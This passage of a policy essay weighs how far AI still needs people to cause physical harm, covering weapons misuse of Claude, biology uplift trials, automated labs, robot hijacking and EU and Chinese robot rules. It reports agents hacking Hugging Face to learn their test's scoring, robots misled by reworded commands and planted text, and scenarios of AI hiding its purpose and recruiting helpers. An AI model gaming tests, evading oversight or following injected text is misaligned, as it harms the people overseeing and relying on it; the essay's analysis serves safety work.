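Lee and his readers argued about how much physical testing an AI would need. Lee said that a million AI systems working at 100 times human speed could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Every simulation leaves things out, and only a real test can show whether they mattered. A supplier may also send a part that doesn't match its specification. One reader replied that engineers don't need to build several skyscrapers that collapse before they build one that stands. He added that an AI could still run some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people.

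The skyscraper is a good example of what past data can do, since engineers have centuries of experience with tall buildings. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying machines. Making a protein outside cells is a well-studied process, yet GPT-5 still had to test thousands of mixtures. Lee seems right that thinking does not yet replace experiments. But robots ran the protein experiments, so tests may delay a capable system less than he expects.

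Researchers can help answer the logistical questions by counting robots, timing the construction of factories and finding out how many people a power station needs. The questions about intelligence concern systems that don't exist, so researchers can only measure how far today's models have come on easier versions of those abilities.

### Weapons developers who used Claude

The best-documented physical danger so far involves people who already wanted weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude for work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, people used Claude to develop or design the weapons' software and systems. The other two concerned buying equipment and gathering intelligence.

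A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. The group was working on a guided rocket and had plans for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. It fired a guided rocket in a field test that appears to have failed, and within hours it asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude.

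In Russia, a small team that Anthropic believes were freelancers worked on software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it to let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* notes that it is unclear whether they tested it in the field. The team claimed to have money from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

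A user in China whom Anthropic links to military research institutions built about 16 software modules for attacking radar and air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes.

In the four development cases, the people had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and the AI supplied engineering work. This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, in which the AI has the plan and needs people to do the physical work. The cases are good evidence that AI can help a weapons programme without acting physically, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could start one. Anthropic also chose them as its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

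Anthropic tested the same skills in simulation. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and could revise it after each flight. These were the success rates of three models:

| Model | Parked, easily visible car (%) | Moving car (%) | All nine settings (%) |
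|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 47 | 20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70 | 20 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. Simulation also leaves out most of what can go wrong with real hardware, which may have been a problem for the rocket team in Yemen. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

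Kimi K3's scores are low, but anyone can download the model and run it privately, so no company can ban its users. If downloadable models reach Opus 5's level, developers will lose most of their power to stop this kind of work.

### Novices in the laboratory

Biological weapons are the usual example of how a few people could kill very many. People fear that AI could give a beginner the skills of a trained biologist, and it nearly does on tasks that involve no lab work. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, among 57 novices working entirely on computers, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

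The largest public test in a real laboratory found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half also had leading models from three companies, with the filters that block dangerous biology turned off.

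| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not measure AI's effect on completion precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues combined results across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The AI group did get further, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

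*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, suggests that bad advice also contributed to this result. Many people had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. One task began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who got that far as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded at the bench, which makes manual skill look like the obstacle.

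The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 participants had worked from a correct plan, so the success rate among people with a correct plan could have been as high as 41%. At that rate, about 25 would have finished the task if all 60 had received good advice, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift.

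Manual skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan still failed. The trial is therefore evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reached more worrying conclusions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were more useful than PhD-level experts at fixing failed experiments. Writing workable instructions is only part of recreating a virus, so the first finding does not contradict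 Hong and colleagues' result. The claim about novices' success in the laboratory comes closer to contradicting it, but that claim is based on internal studies, and without a comparison group's success rate, readers can't tell how much of the success was due to AI.

Earlier laboratory trials were too small to resolve the disagreement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better.

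### People who already have a laboratory

A trained biologist doesn't need AI to teach her basic lab skills such as pipetting. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can help experts try out far more designs than before, and can do some of the design work themselves. AI may therefore increase an expert's ability to cause harm more than a beginner's, even if a test of basic skills shows no benefit from using it.

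Anthropic found five cases of working scientists using Claude for research that could also support biological weapons, but it does not say that any of the scientists meant harm. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

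Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company's cases show that state-linked scientists with access to laboratories want these models enough to evade its controls, though Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Whether any of that research is for weapons depends on the scientists' intentions, which no one can determine from their requests to a model.

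### Laboratories that run their own experiments

In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, an AI might not even need assistants if the laboratory were automated. GPT-5's work on proteins came fairly close to this. Shetty and colleagues at Ginkgo and OpenAI report that the system also interpreted the data, came up with new hypotheses, and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%.

It still needed people, as do other automated laboratories. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes machines that work around the clock while students deal with their faults remotely. Adding equipment is also slow. *LabApprentice* (2026), which presents an agent that programs laboratory robots and checks its work with the instruments, cites one mobile robot that took more than a year to set up with ordinary instruments. The kinds of operation in the agent's tasks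 make up 55% to 63% of those in three collections of laboratory protocols. An experiment that includes one of the missing operations still needs a person or another machine for that step.

Zhu and Cai point out that a laboratory that is easy for an agent to control may be capable of only a few movements, while a dexterous one may be hard to connect to an agent. They also warn against accepting early successes uncritically. In January 2026, the team behind A-Lab, a well-known automated laboratory for making new materials, had to revise its claims about which materials were new and what the laboratory had made.

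Agents are also poor at deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and had them choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. Li and colleagues found the same failure in simulated households and text games. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because it is based on what the scientists actually did, and another experiment might have been just as good.

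Scientists' experience fits these results. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with lab experiments.

An AI that wanted to misuse an automated laboratory would also need the lab's owner to accept the order or fail to notice it. A few human assistants could be easier to deceive than a company whose staff maintain the machines and see what goes into them. For now, the scenario is more plausible with human assistants than without them.

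### Machines that are already connected

Hacking is the area in which AI systems have done the most without human help. Anthropic describes criminals who used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Hackers who targeted an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes. The claim is weak evidence because extortionists have reasons to exaggerate, but it shows how an intrusion could affect a physical machine.

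In these cases people chose the targets. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how their test was scored. METR reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

Someone with access to a machine cannot necessarily cause a disaster with it. If they took over the controller of a water pump, they could cut off the water to a block of flats, but the caretaker could switch the controller to manual and start the pump by hand. An attack on a regional power grid could kill people, because hospitals and heating depend on it and repairs take longer than restarting a pump. The number of deaths would depend on how quickly engineers restored the power.

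### Which conclusions the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for harm by people and weakest for extinction.

| Who pursues the harm | Harm to many people | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI | Documented attempts to build weapons; unclear how much AI added | No direct evidence |
| An AI system by itself | Unrequested attacks on computers, but no physical equivalent in this evidence | Arguments about future systems |

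AI can contribute to serious physical harm without robots. The group in Yemen had a rocket and people to launch it, and it wanted software from Claude. A government or militia with factories and trained staff can use a model's help immediately. Help with software does not guarantee a working weapon, as the failed test shows, but a group that can fire another rocket can learn from its failures.

We don't yet know whether AI could enable a lone beginner to kill thousands of people. The 2025 trial was reassuring about the models it tested, but Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that this was partly because those models made mistakes that newer models no longer make. The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with the models of late 2026, preferably with some participants who already have laboratory training.

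The evidence that an AI system could pursue physical harm itself comes from different systems in different circumstances. Agents have hired people, attacked computers without being told to and helped to run experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about their test rather than trying to hurt anyone. To carry out Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, one system would have to combine these abilities, hide its purpose for months and choose the right experiments. Even the best agents still choose experiments badly, but that does not rule out a much more capable system carrying out the plan.

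Even a very deadly attack would not cause extinction unless it reached people in every country, including those who had taken shelter. An AI that wanted to survive would also have to become self-sufficient first, and even Cotra does not expect that to be more likely than not until the mid-2030s. Lee's and Turchin's arguments about logistics are good reasons to think that an AI could not become self-sufficient soon or in secret by building ordinary robots. Their arguments don't apply to microscopic machines that copy themselves, and the case for extinction through such machines depends almost entirely on how much a superintelligent system could invent.

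## Does the gap between reasoning and physical action make people safer?

AI systems still need people for most physical work. That may protect people, because workers can refuse to help, slow progress in robotics gives people warning, and a robot's mistakes are easy to see and usually happen in one place. Each argument has some truth, but better robots would weaken all of them. These protections also don't help much against harm that doesn't require robots, such as hacking.

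### The power to refuse

Workers already overrule AI managers, as the clerk at Andon Market sometimes does with Luna. They can also act together. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI systems with bodies, mentions a dockworkers' union that recently challenged port automation and won. The dockworkers were resisting automation rather than refusing a dangerous order, but ports that still need dockworkers can't run without their cooperation.

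Refusal matters most in an army, because a coup normally needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, founders of the robot-safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, argue that with enough military automation, a coup would need only a few people at the top.

The best reply is that some plans need only a few helpers. Suppose an AI system needs two people for something dangerous, and one person in 1,000 would agree. It would have to ask about 2,000 people, which is little work for an agent. But any of the 1,998 who refuse might call the police. If each does so with probability r, the chance that nobody does is (1 − r)¹⁹⁹⁸:

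- One in 100 reports the request: about two in a billion.
- One in 10,000 reports it: 82%.

Refusal therefore protects people mainly when those who refuse also tell someone. Few people would report a request that looked harmless, so the protection is weaker if helpers can't tell what they are contributing to. Threats can also overcome refusal, especially if AI systems come to depend on thousands of people rather than tens of millions.

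Refusing can also hurt the people who refuse. If power workers walked out to stop a dangerous AI system, they might also cut off power to hospitals on the same grid.

### How much warning would there be?

Building millions of new robots would take time, because factories take months or years to build, and people would notice more robots in shops and on streets. But robots that people already own can improve much faster, through software updates. Better software can make a large difference, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed with robot arms. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could also put millions of robots under an attacker's control.

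However, an update can't give a robot hands. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run a very capable model on their own computers. Of these, a robot vacuum cleaner can only move around. Lacking a powerful onboard computer may matter less than it seems, because a robot with an internet connection can take instructions from a model in a data centre, although it will react slowly.

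Progress can also be sudden, as it was on precision tasks in autumn 2026 after a flat year. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record and down from more than two and a half hours the year before. Although the robot had a mapped course, its own lane and a support crew, and running doesn't require hands, the 2025 result would have been a very poor guide to 2026.

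A warning is useful only if people can respond in time. The European Union's new requirements for AI in machinery do not have to apply until August 2028. In the 20 months between December 2026 and then, humanoid robot shipments will grow about tenfold if they keep doubling every six months, or 2.4-fold if they double every 16 months.

Vermeer and colleagues therefore want governments to act while designs are still easy to change. But early rules may restrict the wrong things, since nobody knows which robots will sell or how people will use them. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with rules that would make sense for almost any robot, such as requiring a reliable way to stop it.

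### Mistakes that people can see

When a robot drops a plate, anyone in the room can see the mistake, and only that plate breaks. Mistakes made through software can be harder to notice and do more widespread damage. Claude's false tip to the police was not discovered for two months, and a single software fault can affect a million accounts at once.

Robots that run the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 10,000 robots injures someone on one day in 10,000. If the accidents are independent, there will be about one a day, which gives the maker plenty of evidence that something is wrong. If a shared fault makes every robot injure someone on the same day, the average is the same, but there will be 10,000 injuries at once about every 27 years, perhaps with no earlier accident to warn anyone.

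Stopping a fleet of robots may also be slow. Alt and colleagues point out that someone might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut down or reconfigure them. A permanent network connection would make this much faster, but hackers could use it too.

Some physical mistakes are also hard to see at first. A robot could hand a knife to a toddler without bumping into anyone, and a badly aligned pump can run normally for weeks. Once the harm occurs, people often can't undo it. Being able to see mistakes helps much more with small, frequent accidents than with rare or delayed ones.

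### What a general-purpose model adds to a robot

Robots injured people long before language models existed. Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of AI-controlled robots into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and accept that many of these risks extend those of AI without a body. For example, a home robot can leak private information as a phone can, but it can also move its cameras into the bedroom.

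Putting a general-purpose model in charge of a robot creates some dangers of its own. One is that someone who takes over the robot may be able to do more with it. A hacker can do little with a robot vacuum cleaner, as Vermeer and colleagues note, but could use a humanoid to do many of the things a person can.

People can also talk a robot into doing something harmful. Barez and his colleagues found that AI-controlled robots rejected openly malicious commands but accepted hazardous ones after simple rewording, with no need to tamper with the hardware. The instruction can also come from the robot's surroundings rather than its user. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags misled real robots, under varied lighting and from different angles.

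A robot's safety also depends more on its surroundings than a chatbot's does. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a bomb, whoever asks. But as Barez observes, a robot pours boiling water with the same movement whether a mug or a child's hand is underneath. A list of forbidden actions can't solve this, because a kitchen robot that refused to pour would be of little use. Perlo and colleagues give another example, a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

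Alt and colleagues also predict that an advanced robot could remove its own safety devices, since it may be able to reach them. This is a good argument for putting some safeguards where the robot can't reach them.

When a robot causes an accident, it is often unclear whether responsibility lies with the owner who gave the command, the company that built the robot or the developer of the model. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles a similar question for driverless cars by making an authorised company legally responsible while the car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues think that rule will be harder to copy for robots in homes and care work, which lack the body of law that cars already have.

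The RAND paper focuses on hijacked robots. An individual might use one to stalk or attack a person, and an organised group might use many in a terror campaign. In the worst case, a hostile state or an AI system beyond human control exploits a weakness shared by many robots and directs them all at once. Vermeer and colleagues describe a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which vehicles also block the emergency services. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and the paper does not cover robots that an enemy builds for its own army.

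### RAND's options and their costs

Vermeer and colleagues start with robots that are safe by design, then add protection against hackers and tampering, and finally laws, liability and bans. They offer nine sample policies. Several refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They discuss economic costs mainly in general terms, but the likely drawbacks of each policy are fairly easy to work out:

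| Policy | Likely drawback |
|---|---|
| Ban AGI from robot controllers | Robots lose the most flexible planners |
| Ban AGI from creating or downloading controllers without human approval and supervision | People have to supervise every new program |
| Ban wireless reception except from authorised sources | Robots lose access to many online services |
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Robots work more slowly and lift less |
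| Allow software updates only by wire at authorised charging stations | An urgent repair has to wait until the robot docks |
| Require a secure wireless link for authorised human controllers | Hackers have an obvious target |
| Require receivers for signals that keep robots away from people or sites | Someone could send false signals |
| Require safe-shutdown modes | A faulty robot still has to find a safe place to stop |
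| Require a beacon that reports location and status | Owners lose some privacy |

A ban on AGI would be hard to apply while people disagree about what the term means. A ban on language models would be easier to define but would mean giving up a lot, since they now lead Playground's robot index. Requiring supervision of every new program would also affect how language models ordinarily control robots.

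Updating robots by wire rather than wirelessly would make them harder to hijack remotely. It would not help if an attacker had already corrupted the manufacturer's official update, because each robot would install that update the next time it charged.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that nearly all restrictions on what robots can do, and perhaps all of them, would harm the economy. Restrictions would also be difficult to enforce, because a manufacturer could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not easily check millions of robots.

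One proposal is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. A pharmacy robot that fetches small boxes doesn't need the strength to lift a person. This limits what a hijacker can do with the robot, but a buyer may need several specialised robots to do the work of one humanoid.

Limits on robots' speed and force look like the best value among the nine policies. They don't depend on a definition of AGI, and if the manufacturer builds them into the motors, they don't depend on the model's judgement either. They are not enough by themselves, because a slow, weak robot can still open a gas valve.

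### Has slow progress made people complacent?

One could argue that a wide gap is dangerous. While robots are poor at most jobs, politicians have little reason to regulate them, and the rules may still be unfinished when the robots improve. People also get less practice at living with robots. If robots had improved as steadily as chatbots, the public would have learned from accidents involving mediocre robots run by mediocre models. Instead, the first robots good enough for most homes may run on models that already plan better than the robots' owners do.

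Current safety standards partly support this argument. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing international standards missed walking robots in workplaces because the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* would cover walking robots, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026.

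Walking robots need their own standard partly because cutting the power, the usual response to an emergency, can make them fall on someone. The draft standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Robots in homes come under the service-robot standard, which dates from 2014. A revision of it, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026.

Research has also been uneven. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered hacking, standards or social effects. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, before the standards are ready. He relies heavily on one company's view, but the ISO draft is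 still unfinished, which supports his point about the standards.

Slow progress hasn't stopped governments from preparing. The European Union passed a law on autonomous machines in 2023, when almost nobody owned a humanoid robot, and China has published standards while most of its humanoids are still entertainers or research equipment. It is harder to write rules for a machine that has no fixed job.

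### What the European Union requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers many kinds of robot, though not driverless cars or aerial drones. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
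- It must record data about safety decisions that its software makes, and its records must last for a year.
- People must be able to correct it at all times.

Machines in general must resist tampering with their safety software and stay safe if they lose their network connection, and most need an emergency stop.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether a language model qualifies if it writes new programs and keeps notes but its underlying network doesn't change. The term "defined task" is also hard to apply to a robot whose main attraction is that it will try whatever its owner asks.

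The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that independent assessors must check machine-learning components that perform a safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave those functions to ordinary software. Barez similarly recommends zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical brake that works even when the AI is wrong. But if other systems handle safety, the language model that plans the robot's work might receive much less scrutiny.

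Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law, the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace-safety standards, says that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

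In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record that would show why. They fear the new requirements will be weaker than the old ones. Manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

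Their concern about the content of the new rules is reasonable, because nobody has seen them yet. The delay is a weaker argument against the change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the same date, August 2028, for AI safety components in other regulated products, so the rules for machinery will not apply later than the rules for those products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that the regulation's basic safety requirements still apply in the meantime.

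### China's standards and the companies' own tests

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a newspaper report, says they recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also set minimum success rates for picking up objects with one arm, at 90% for rigid objects and 85% for soft or fragile ones. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still fail to pick up about one in seven soft or fragile objects.

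The speed limit is useful only if the robot can stop quickly, and language models are too slow for that. The Chinese standards deal with this by requiring the robot to recalculate its whole-body movements at least every 20 milliseconds, so in practice a fast controller has to work beneath the language model.

These standards are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the government wants at least 100 by 2028. It also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, so deployment may well outpace the standards.

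AI companies also share responsibility for safety, since their models can now control robots that other companies build. Anthropic has published tests of its models with a robot dog, a drone and simulated weapons. Outsiders can see from these tests how quickly the danger is growing, but the tests don't limit what a customer can connect to a model. The models' refusals are a poor substitute for such limits, because they were rare in Robocurve's trials with robot arms.

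### Keeping people necessary

If AI's dependence on people is a protection, governments could try to preserve it. Timothy B. Lee's physicalism would keep people firmly in control of power plants and factories. Vermeer and colleagues suggest human monitoring at crucial points in hazardous operations, and consider a ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the farm-machinery association CEMA, describes a more modest rule that requires an autonomous machine to report to a human supervisor who can stop it. A government could extend the idea to AI infrastructure by reserving certain jobs at chip plants, power stations and data centres for people.

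The economic objection is that companies would have to pay people for work that machines could do more cheaply. At $30 an hour, staffing one job around the clock costs about $263,000 a year. A large power station could afford a few such jobs. A company that kept its whole workforce while its competitors used robots would probably lose business, and a country that required companies to keep their whole workforce might lose the industry.

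Making only a few people necessary is affordable, but it gives the least protection because an attacker has only a few people to bribe or threaten. The kind of work they do matters too. A hacker may be able to bypass someone who approves decisions on a screen, but not someone who has to turn a valve that has no motor.

People may also lose the skills that made them necessary. Alt and colleagues warn that when a machine takes over a process, people gradually forget how to run or even control it. A supervisor who has only watched a robot repair pumps may be little help when the robot stops working. Regular practice without the machines would help, though some production would be lost.

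### Signs that the protection is weakening

Several organisations already publish figures that would show AI systems needing less human help or robots becoming more capable:

| What to watch | Recent figure | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driverless taxis travel between stops for remote help | About 206 miles for Waymo, July to September 2026 | California's regulator publishes the underlying data |
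| Odds that the leading robot system outscores π0 | About 100 to 1 | Playground |
| Successes by a simulated humanoid in new rooms | 61 of 100 attempts | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanoids shipped for manufacturing, warehousing and logistics | About 4,000 in the first half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Refusals of hazardous robot tasks | 22 of 300 trials | Robocurve |
| Cost and working time of humanoids | Newer robots work longer between charges | Agility Robotics, in its company reports |
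| People needed to keep AI systems running | Ajeya Cotra's guess of tens of millions | Nobody measures it |

The taxi figure is especially useful because it comes from real work. If the distance between stops rose tenfold, Waymo could run the same service with far fewer remote staff, and those staff would have less power to stop the service by walking out. The robot test scores would probably rise earlier, but they are weak evidence of how many people a working fleet needs.

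Records of near misses would be better evidence about safety than any of these. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some robots to record data about their safety decisions, which could reveal a shared fault before it injures anyone. But manufacturers have to provide this data only when a national authority makes a reasoned request for it to check that a machine complies with the law.
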